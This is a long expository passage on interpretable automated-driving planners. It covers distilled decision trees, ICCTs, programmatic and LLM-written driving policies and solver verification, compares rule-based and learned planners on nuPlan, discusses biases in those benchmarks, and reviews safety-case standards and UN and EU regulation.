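*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that no weighting helps if a tree is a poor fit for what the network does. Recent work therefore looks at how small a tree can get before it fails. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes distilled trees step by step and merges branches that become redundant. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree of limited depth kept the original network's 100% success rate on a control task.

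### Explaining the network or replacing it

A distilled tree can serve two purposes. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the tree as a surrogate, which helps explain what the network does while the network keeps acting. Like other post hoc explanations, the tree can disagree with the network it explains. If it agreed with a driving network on 97% of decisions, and the network made ten decisions a second, the two would disagree about 18 times a minute. An engineer investigating a crash would want to know about those moments, because a simple tree is likely to miss unusual decisions.

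If the tree drives instead of the network, differences between their outputs no longer make the explanation false, because the path through the tree is how the decision was made. The network was used only to train the tree. Paleja and colleagues object to distillation because the tree only approximates the network, but this objection applies to a tree used to explain the network's decisions. A tree that drives should be judged by how well it drives.

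### Training the tree directly

Paleja and colleagues train their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Each leaf holds a short formula instead of a fixed action. The small tree below has the same form, with invented numbers and all speeds in m/s.

```
Is the time gap under 2.5 s?
├── no:  accelerate at 0.05 × (30 − speed)
└── yes: is the time to collision under 10 s?
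         ├── no:  hold speed
         └── yes: brake at 0.25 × closing speed
```

In the braking example the time gap is 2 s, the time to collision is 8 s and the closing speed is 5 m/s. Both answers are yes, so the car brakes at 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 m/s², as in candidate B. An engineer can also see that the car would have held its speed if the vehicle ahead had been doing more than 16 m/s, because the time to collision would then have exceeded 10 s.

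The tree's sharp thresholds would make the car switch repeatedly between braking and holding speed. After about 1.6 seconds of braking, the time to collision reaches 10 s and the tree switches to holding speed. The time to collision then falls back below 10 s, so the car brakes again. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* includes this kind of chattering among its measures of a distilled tree.

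Sharp thresholds also make a tree hard to train. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient to follow. The usual remedy is a soft split, which sends the decision down both branches in proportion to

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}}$$

where $x$ holds the inputs, $w$ their weights, $b$ the threshold and $\alpha$ the steepness. Suppose the lower split has a weight of −0.5 for time to collision and −0.2 for time gap, with $b = -5$ and $\alpha = 1$. In the example $w \cdot x - b$ is 0.6, so the braking branch counts for 65% and the other branch for 35%. Gradients can adjust all these numbers, but a person can't easily read a tree in which every branch contributes to every action.

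An ICCT makes each split crisp during training. It keeps only the input with the largest weight, here time to collision, and sends the whole decision down one branch. For a time to collision of 8 s, the split becomes −0.5 × 8 + 5 > 0, which is true whenever the time to collision is under 10 s. The tree acts on the crisp split, but training computes its adjustments as if the split were soft. A similar selection leaves each leaf formula with only a few inputs.

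The driving tests used four simulated tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane. In the two ring-road tasks, the goal is to smooth the surrounding traffic, by adjusting speed on a single-lane ring or by also changing lanes on a multi-lane one. The last task uses a figure-eight road, where vehicles cross paths in the middle. The table gives average scores over five training runs. The ICCTs have 16 leaves, with two inputs in each leaf formula.

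| Policy | Numbers in the policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distilled with DAgger | 46–122 | 395 | 121.5 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Soft tree made crisp after training | 61–77 | −43,526 | 68.1 | 665 | 323 |
| ICCT | 125–205 | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Small network | 103–221 | 475 | 121.8 | 646 | 868 |
| Medium network | 407–3,266 | 468 | 121.8 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
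| Large network | 69,377–83,458 | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

The second row shows why the timing of hardening matters. Hardening a soft tree only after training changes the policy, and on lane keeping the hardened tree failed completely.

Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs match or beat their baselines "by up to 33%" in driving. That figure comes only from the multi-lane ring and compares the best ICCT (1,281) with the average of the three networks (966). The gain over the best of the three is about 3%. The large network's average varied widely between runs, so some runs probably went badly. The claim that ICCTs have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters is based on a comparison with the large network. The medium network, which did better on this task, had only about 12 times as many parameters as the best ICCT.

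On these tasks, a tree with 15 splits drove about as well as a network. The distilled tree did too, except in lane keeping, and it had the highest score in the table on the figure of eight. But in the three traffic tasks, the policy received the exact position and speed of every vehicle on the road, information that no real car has.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper, adds simulated roads with the lane layouts of two American motorways. It also reports a study in which 34 people rated ICCTs as easier to follow and quicker to check than neural networks. The paper proves that a deep enough ICCT can approximate any continuous control function, but a very deep tree is no longer readable.

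### Policies written as programs

A program can express things that are awkward in a tree, such as a sum over past measurements. In 2018, Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide a search for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reproduce an example, which computes a command $u$ from the engine speed $r$:

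$$u_t = 3.97\,(\varepsilon - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_i (\varepsilon - r_i) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

The target $\varepsilon$ is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The first term depends on the current difference from the target, the second on past differences and the third on how fast the engine speed is changing. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the car will stay on the track in a sharp bend, because that depends on how the car responds.

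Verma and colleagues also found that their programs could drive on unfamiliar tracks where networks crashed. This would be a strong argument for programs, but Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they were slower. They trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed, and the lap times support their suspicion.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
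|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks were less dependable than the table suggests. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. About a quarter of those 13 then failed on each of the two new tracks. Even so, the results weaken the idea that a policy drives better on new roads just because it is a program.

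Language models have since made driving programs much easier to produce. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to write a decision tree as Python code. One copy of the model describes driving tactics in words, another turns them into code, and a third reads crash reports from a simulator and suggests corrections. The code picks one of five actions each second, such as "slower" or "lane left". Each decision takes less than a microsecond, compared with 12 to 14 seconds for DiLu, which consults a language model for every decision.

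ADRD drove safely for 25 seconds on average in dense four-lane traffic, compared with 23 for DiLu and 11 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. In the densest traffic it lasted under 14 seconds, in a simulator whose slowest speed is 20 m/s. Its trees also grew as the driving got harder. For an aggressive driving style in much lighter traffic, the tree had only slightly more nodes at the heaviest of three densities than at the lightest (65 against 49), but its depth rose from 10 to 34. A person may then have to check dozens of conditions in a row to explain one lane change.

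Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, moved this approach to the CARLA simulator. GPT-5.2 alternately writes driving programs and harder traffic scenarios intended to make them fail. The programs receive the car's own motion, the nearest traffic light and a short description of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In a new town, they finished 71% of drives without an infraction. COvolve keeps a collection of programs and picks one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities chosen to protect against the worst case. Each program is readable, but an investigator would first need a record of which one was driving. Using only the latest program avoids the random choice, but it succeeded in 62% of drives.

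Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Code Evolution for Control* that their evolved programs earned less reward on average than neural policies but did better on safety-critical measures.

A compromise is to let programs handle only part of the driving. In *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents study records of past drives and rewrite a library of driving skills, while the weights of the neural driving model stay fixed. During a merge, for example, a program can set the speed while the network steers. On CARLA routes kept out of this process, the driving score of one model, AutoMoT, rose from 25 to 52. The system is a grey box because an engineer could read why the car waited before merging, but not why the network steered as it did or why the small vision-language model proposed certain tasks for the programs.

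### What a solver can prove

Another advantage of trees and short programs over networks is that software can check them for every possible input. The engineer states a property and uses a tool called a solver to search for an input that violates it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

An engineer could use a solver to check whether the small tree above satisfies the property "if the time gap is under 1 s, the car brakes". The solver would quickly return a counterexample, such as two vehicles 5 m apart, both doing 15 m/s. The time gap is 0.33 s, but the tree keeps the car's speed constant because the car isn't closing in. The engineer could fix this by changing one leaf. The tree already satisfies the weaker property "the car never accelerates if the time gap is under 2.5 s" for every input.

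Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether a tree with 31 nodes could ever lose a simplified version of Pong. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one node at the top of the tree, and a second check proved that the new tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. The proof was possible because they had exact equations for how the ball moves. They had no such equations for the real video game, so they could only measure how far the inputs could change around a given situation before the tree's action changed.

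The best-known driving example, *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021), uses trees to estimate where another driver is heading, for example which exit of a junction they will take. Each tree starts from a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at every branch. In one case, the tree for "straight on" multiplied by 1.97 because the vehicle was in the correct lane and by 0.30 because it was angled to the left, which gives 0.291 with unrounded weights. The system then compares the likelihoods of all possible goals. GRIT was about as accurate as a neural network at two of four sites and slightly less accurate at the other two.

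Brewitt and colleagues translated the trees into logic and tested several properties.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| A vehicle in the left-turn lane most probably turns left | proved at one junction |
| A vehicle in the straight-on lane most probably goes straight on | false |
| A vehicle in the straight-on lane has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on | proved at one junction |
| Predictions never become less certain as the vehicle approaches its goal | false |
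| Being in the correct lane never lowers a goal's likelihood | proved for 43 of 47 trees |
| If a vehicle has stopped with nothing stopped in front of it, an oncoming vehicle never lowers the likelihood of a goal across that lane | proved for 44 of 47 trees |

For the second property, the solver found a counterexample, a vehicle in the straight-on lane but angled to the left, far from the junction, with zero speed and negative acceleration. The tree gave it a 0.80 probability of turning left, and Brewitt and colleagues judged that the tree was right and their own expectation was wrong. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) describes *GRIT*'s successor, which can handle roads that are partly hidden from view. The researchers proved that, all else being equal, hiding a particular input never makes the successor's prediction more certain.

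These proofs cover what the trees output. They don't show that the other driver will do what the tree predicts, and they don't cover the car's own actions. To prove that a driving tree never causes a collision, engineers would need equations for how everyone else on the road behaves, as Bastani and colleagues had for the ball. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, and a proof about a tree would need similar assumptions.

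### Nineteen neurons

Another way to make a policy readable is to use a very small neural network. *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that steered a car along its lane with 19 neurons and 253 connections, in a layout inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. Each neuron's value changes over time according to an equation. An engineer can write out the whole circuit, plot every neuron's value during a drive and see which ones change before the car turns.

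It is debatable whether this makes the system a white box. The 19 neurons receive 32 features from an ordinary image network, and neither the features nor the neurons are labelled with what they represent. An engineer might find that the car steers left whenever feature 12 rises, without knowing whether that feature represents a lane marking, the kerb or the shadow of a crash barrier. The neurons also influence one another over time, so an engineer could follow the arithmetic without understanding it. Nineteen neurons are still far easier to audit than millions, and a fault among them would be easier to find. But the image network does most of the interpretation of the road, so the car as a whole is a dark grey box.

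### Perception and size

The trees and programs avoid unnamed features because their inputs are already readable. The Pong tree received the ball's position and speed, not the screen image. ADRD, COvolve and the ICCTs received their measurements from a simulator, and GRIT used recorded vehicle tracks and maps. In a real car, a perception network would have to supply these values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* suggests that in automated driving a neural network could handle perception and a distilled tree could serve as a readable "Safety Layer" for planning.

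Like the Intelligent Driver Model and safety filters, a tree can't detect errors in its inputs. If perception overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, the log would still correctly show which branch the car took and why, but the fault would lie in a network that nobody can read. Solver proofs can't rule out such errors either, because they cover every possible input to the tree but not whether the input matches the road.

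Size is the other limit, and it is a bigger problem for a safety assessor than for a crash investigator. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, but if it is well balanced, any single decision passes through only about nine tests. A crash investigator could read those nine tests and explain the decision. A safety assessor who wants to know what the car will do in general would have to understand all 385 leaves, or nearly 5,000 for the running robot's tree. A solver can still check a tree of that size, but only for properties that someone has thought to specify.

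## Whether transparency costs driving performance

The decision trees that drove about as well as neural networks were tested in simple simulations and given exact measurements of the surrounding traffic. Real traffic is harder, and many engineers expect a readable planner to drive worse than a neural network there. Critics of that view reply that people assume this performance loss far more often than they measure it.

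### The two positions

The argument for a trade-off between transparency and performance is that traffic varies enormously, a model needs many adjustable numbers to capture that variety, and nobody can follow a model with millions of them. Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025) defend a moderate version in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*. They think engineers can fully explain how a car controls its speed and steering, but can't feasibly explain perception in the same detail. They also suspect that decision trees and rule lists would miss some of the nuances of traffic. They therefore consider full transparency "likely impractical" and recommend readable models for high-level decisions such as lane changes, with black boxes for perception. The paper offers no measurements, so it shows only that the trade-off is plausible.

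*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. Its examples come from outside driving. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial model with more than 130 inputs that American courts use. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team found errors in the data by reading the results, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

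Despite the word "myth", her claim applies mainly to data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. For images, she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains, and says only that some kinds of interpretability do not reduce accuracy. She also allows that some field may need a complete black box, although she had not come across one.

A car handles both kinds of data. Its cameras produce pixels, but a planner can work from a list of positions and speeds, which are highly meaningful features. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a readable planner to do well when another component supplies that list. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same of a car that is readable all the way from pixels to brakes. The nuPlan benchmark gives planners the list and a map, so it tests her claim under favourable conditions.

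### How a rule-based planner won

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a planner called PDM-Closed, which contains no neural network:

1. It searches the map for lanes that follow the route and takes their centreline.
2. It assumes that every other road user keeps its current speed and direction.
3. It runs the Intelligent Driver Model with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It does this along the centreline and 1 m to either side, which gives 15 candidates.
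4. It simulates how the car would follow each candidate over four seconds.
5. It scores the results for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort.
6. It drives the best candidate, or makes an emergency stop if that candidate would collide within two seconds.

In the braking example, suppose the speed limit is 25 m/s and the Intelligent Driver Model has the same parameters as before. Even the policy with the highest target speed brakes at 2.6 m/s², so all 15 candidates slow down and the scores determine only how hard the car brakes. An engineer can check every step, and would also notice that the planner never considers the lane change, candidate C, because its own candidates move at most 1 m sideways.

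Dauner and colleagues tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types. Scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop columns cover nuPlan's two kinds of traffic, reactive and replayed.

| Planner | Method | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | network | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | network | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | network | 72 | 73 | 64 |
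| PDM-Open | network | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and network | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Rudin complains that people illustrate the trade-off between transparency and performance by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In this comparison, a formula from 2000 drove better than every network. PDM-Closed beat the best network by 20 points and did poorly only at predicting what the human driver had done.

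PDM-Hybrid doubled the weak open-loop score without changing how the car drives. It adds a small network that corrects only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole trajectory, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive score fell from 92 to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of the three scores.

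### Learned planners catch up

Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed by a small margin. The table combines results from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) and *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives results on interPlan, a set of 80 rare situations such as crashed cars and jaywalkers. Cells are blank where there is no comparable figure.

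| Planner | Method | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | network | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | rules and network | 94.3 | 92.9 | |
| FlowDrive | network | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive* | rules and network | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| CaRL | network | 91.3 | 90.6 | |
| GIGAFLOW | network | | 93.8 | |
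| Mosaic | rules and network | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| TerraZero | network | | 94.2 | |

In reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW scores 1.7 points higher than PDM-Closed, and TerraZero scores 2.1 points higher than PDM-Closed. A variant of CaRL scores 93.9 and 93.1 in the two traffic modes, about a point above PDM-Closed in each. Wu and colleagues describe TerraZero as the first fully learned planner to rank first on both Val14 and interPlan. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports a 1.1-point lead for a diffusion-based planner, averaged over six nuPlan settings.

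CaRL, GIGAFLOW and TerraZero all learned by trial and error in simulation, whereas the weaker networks mostly learned to imitate recordings. This suggests that the networks of 2023 lost because of how engineers trained them, and that opacity itself neither helped nor hurt performance.

Rule-based planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes RAD, a planner with no learned parts, which can change lanes and find a new route. In reactive traffic on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, RAD scored 80.5 and PDM-Closed scored 75.2. RAD also beat PDM-Closed on Val14. Some of PDM-Closed's deficit therefore came from a missing manoeuvre, which engineers could add without making the planner less readable.

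Mosaic combines the two approaches. At each step, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* both propose a trajectory, a shared check rejects any that would cause a collision, and a formula scores the rest. If neither passes, the car makes an emergency stop, which happened in 0.12% of steps. Each planner on its own caused 25 collisions on Val14, and Mosaic caused 16. As with other rule checks, a log can show which trajectory was chosen and on what grounds, but not why the network proposed its trajectory. The two proposals scored equally in 53% of steps, and in those cases Mosaic uses the network's by default.

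### A benchmark that resembles the planner

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed's scoring closely resembles nuPlan's. The planner in effect estimates each candidate's benchmark score and drives the one with the highest estimate. *MDG* (2025) therefore marks PDM-Closed in its results as a method with prior knowledge of the scoring.

The objection is fair, but it now applies to many learned planners too, because knowing the scoring formula helps both readable and opaque planners. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately chose a training reward with the same optimum as the metric used to test their planner in CARLA. On NAVSIM, trajectory scorers learn from a program that applies the benchmark's own rules. *MomADv2* (2026) explains that NAVSIM even measures progress against PDM-Closed, yet the best camera-based networks now outscore PDM-Closed there.

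The simulated traffic is a bigger worry, because in reactive mode the other vehicles follow the same car-following formula as PDM-Closed. Rahmani and colleagues note that such formulas don't reproduce well how much individual drivers vary. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model trained on real traffic to control the nearby vehicles instead, and reran the planners.

| Planner | Random scenarios, formula → learned traffic | Hard scenarios, formula → learned traffic |
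|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |
| PlanTF (network) | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 → 94.3 | 68.8 → 85.9 |

PDM-Closed stayed ahead of both networks in random scenarios but fell behind them in hard ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that the old traffic made rule-based planners look better than they are. The last row suggests that the new traffic may do the same for imitators. A replay ignores everything around it, so it can score 94 only if the other vehicles behave much as they did in the recording, and such traffic also suits a network trained to copy recordings. *RAD-LAD* points out that the selection of hard scenarios favoured cases where PDM-Closed fails, so they are also a doubtful basis for comparison.

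Scoring can also make a readable planner look worse than it is. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built a controller that turns nine groups of driving rules into penalties and logs how far it broke them at every step. On 150 Waymo recordings, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of replayed human driving, although its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower. On two rules that measure closeness to the human's path, it was 10.1 points worse. A benchmark that combined both kinds of rules would lower the controller's score for taking a different but acceptable path. The controller also received the recorded path as a weak guide, which a car on the road would not have.

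### What each technique costs

To measure how much a transparency technique reduces driving performance, engineers have to test the same model with and without it, and for several techniques no such comparison exists. Rankings can't isolate this effect because they compare whole planners that differ in many ways. The scores below use different scales and tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

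| Technique | Driving result without → with it | Extra labels | Added computing or delay | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of a trained planner | unchanged | none | one extra pass, or up to 21 minutes per scene | which image regions affect the plan |
| Sparse autoencoder in GTRS | 0.524 → 0.497 | none for training | one small network | some of the 256 features behind the scores |
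| Concept bottleneck (CW-Net) | changed by under 1% | concepts for 130 million examples | a concept classifier replaces the reward layer | which concept values set the score |
| Occupancy grid the planner must use | **no matched comparison** with an opaque input | positions of road users | predicting the grid | which place and moment made a path costly |
| Written reasons (Alpamayo 1) | left the road 35% less often | written reasons | generating text before the path | little, as the path depends weakly on the text |
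| Equation with a learned correction | **no matched comparison** for a planner | none | a short formula | the equation's share of the acceleration |
| Rule guard on TFv6 | Bench2Drive: 94.5 → 89 | none | five rules and a small optimisation | why the guard changed a command |
| Rule-based refinement of Diffusion Planner | 82.4 → 92.9, reactive | none | a rule-based step after the network | how rules altered the network's plan |
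| Collision check in Mosaic | 92.8 → 94.2, reactive | none | about the same as the checks it replaced | why a trajectory was rejected |
| Control tree with 16 leaves | lane keeping: 478 → 459 | none | less than the large network it replaces | the whole policy, given measured inputs |
| Fully rule-based planner (PDM-Closed) | **no matched comparison** | none | 104 ms per step, against 14 ms for CaRL | all planning, given objects and a map |

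The table gives no evidence that making a model readable greatly reduces driving performance in general. The clearest drop comes from the guard on TFv6, at about five points on familiar roads. Refining a network's plan with rules brings the largest gains, but these are on nuPlan, where rules that resemble the scoring have an advantage. FlowDrive's refinement also makes the network generate more varied candidates, so its gain of 7.6 points isn't due to rules alone.

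The small losses in driving performance are less impressive because most of the techniques leave the main computation opaque, as the last column shows. The evidence is weakest for the two that make a whole policy readable. For one, it comes from simple simulated roads. For the other, PDM-Closed, there is no clear way to define the same model without readability for comparison. PDM-Closed is also the only one that is clearly slower. CaRL, whose network has only 2 million weights, runs about seven times as fast because it doesn't simulate 15 futures before each decision.

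### What an average score hides

The Val14 score is an average over 1,118 scenarios, so one crash lowers it by at most 0.09 points. In Le Large and colleagues' runs, FlowDrive* scored 0.8 points higher than PDM-Closed, although both caused 25 collisions. Learned planners' current lead of about two points could therefore come from fewer crashes or just from faster progress.

Rare events barely affect such an average. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced the interPlan test, where PDM-Closed's score dropped from 92 to 42. It stopped behind obstacles that it should have driven around and scored zero in every scenario with crashed cars. With jaywalkers it did worse than the plain Intelligent Driver Model, because it looks only two seconds ahead when it compares speeds. These are weaknesses of a short list of rules, but no other planner in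 that test did better, and Diffusion Planner later scored only 25.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules won't scale to rare situations, because each new kind of situation needs its own rules. They point to PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert for CARLA, which scored 73 on long routes against CaRL's 64. PDM-Lite receives the type of each upcoming hazard, which no real car has, and applies rules written for that type. TerraZero's result on interPlan supports their argument, though interPlan has only ten scenarios of each type.

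Networks trained by trial and error also have rare failures, which are harder to find because nobody can read the policy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves. They crossed junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles giving way. nuPlan's score has terms for collisions, road boundaries, direction, progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, but none for stop signs, so a planner that ignored them could still score highly if it avoided collisions.

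Open-loop scores can mislead even more. Dauner and colleagues gave PDM-Open different inputs and compared its open-loop score with its driving in reactive traffic.

| Input to PDM-Open | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Current motion of the car | 69 | 51 |
| Current and past motion | 72 | 38 |
| Current motion and centreline | 85 | 54 |
| Current and past motion, and centreline | 86 | 54 |

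None of these versions receives information about other vehicles, yet the last one had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested. In the first two rows, adding the past motion raised the open-loop score by 3 points and lowered the driving score by 13. A car that has been braking for a second will usually still be braking a moment later, so a network can predict the recording well by continuing the car's own motion. In closed loop, the network then continues its own mistakes. *CarPLAN* (2026) avoids this shortcut by giving its planner only the car's current state. Judged by open-loop tests alone, PDM-Closed would have seemed to show that readable planners drive badly.

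nuPlan's perfect inputs favour every planner on it, but they may help rule-based ones most. Errors in predicting other road users matter surprisingly little to PDM-Closed. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), replacing its constant-speed assumption with the true future raised its score in replayed traffic only from 92.8 to 93.8. Errors in where things are now could matter more. Karnchanachari and colleagues did test some nuPlan planners with lower-quality perception, but the Val14 scores assume exact positions and a detailed map. One wrong gap from a perception network would affect all 15 candidates at once.

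## What safety approval, crash investigation and drivers require

A benchmark score helps engineers compare planners, but other people need different information about an automated car. In the braking example, a safety assessor needs reason to believe that the car will slow down behind almost any vehicle it meets. If the car fails to slow down, a crash investigator needs to find out why. A driver may have only a few seconds to decide whether to take over. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues also work out what each group needs from an explanation in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*.

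### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a car is safe enough for a particular use, such as driving on motorways in dry weather. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, gives evidence for each and explains why that evidence is sufficient. Part of a safety case for the braking example might look like this.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Perception reports the gap and closing speed to within 5% | tests on labelled recordings, sorted by distance, weather and type of vehicle |
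| Given those values, the planner brakes early enough | simulation, or a solver proof if the planner is a small tree |
| If the planner fails to brake, a separate check does | tests in which engineers make the planner fail on purpose |
| The company notices failures after launch | monitoring of near misses |

Engineers can test the claim about the planner separately only if they can read what is passed to the planner. If a single network turns images into a trajectory, the claims in the top two rows merge into one claim that the car brakes early enough given the images. Engineers then have to test the whole network at once.

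Such tests can still be strong evidence. If a car passes $n$ independent tests without failing, its failure rate in similar situations is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 successful approaches to slower vehicles put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. But this bound applies only to situations like those tested. If all 3,000 vehicles had working brake lights, the tests could not reveal whether the planner depends on them. An altered scene could expose that dependence, and engineers could then add the missing tests. Explanations can therefore help an assessor judge whether the tests are adequate, even when the evidence of safety comes from the tests.

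### What the standards ask of a learned component

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often drivers encounter the situation and how easily they could control it. They then trace every safety requirement through the design to the code and the tests. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no particular weight implements "brake for a slower vehicle". Even if the program that runs the network has no bugs, the car can still fail to brake. As Kuznietsov and colleagues point out, the standard was not designed for such systems.

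ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that this requires a numerical target for each hazard, but that the standard doesn't define the targets for AI functions. Tests can show that a network meets a target, but finding the triggering conditions takes some understanding of causes. Engineers can often gain that understanding by varying the scene, without examining the network's internals.

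ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers the choice of training data, safety requirements for the learned component, testing, and monitoring after launch. Explainability is one way to support the safety argument.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole automated vehicle. It requires a safety case, which an independent assessor checks, and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no type of model.

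A company has to explain why its data and tests justify its claims, but none of the four requires a person to be able to follow the network's computation. Kuznietsov and colleagues are stricter, arguing that black boxes cannot currently be certified for safety and that explainable AI is essential. Their review predates ISO/PAS 8800, which lets companies make a safety argument without a readable network. That argument is still harder to make for a black box, because an assessor has less reason to expect good test results to carry over to new situations.

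### The law in December 2026

Two United Nations instruments set out the new international rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write such rules into their own law. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, but Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

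UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible test environments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor their cars in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules relied on a safety case and set no single performance threshold. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

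The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance treats this as a general, technology-neutral comparison, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they apply it. A readable planner therefore gets no automatic advantage. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

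The European Commission already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which require manufacturers to document their safety management and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU was likely to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves type-approved vehicles to vehicle law. Its requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, transparency and human oversight, do not apply directly to these vehicles, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions in areas such as employment and credit, but this right does not cover driving decisions such as braking.

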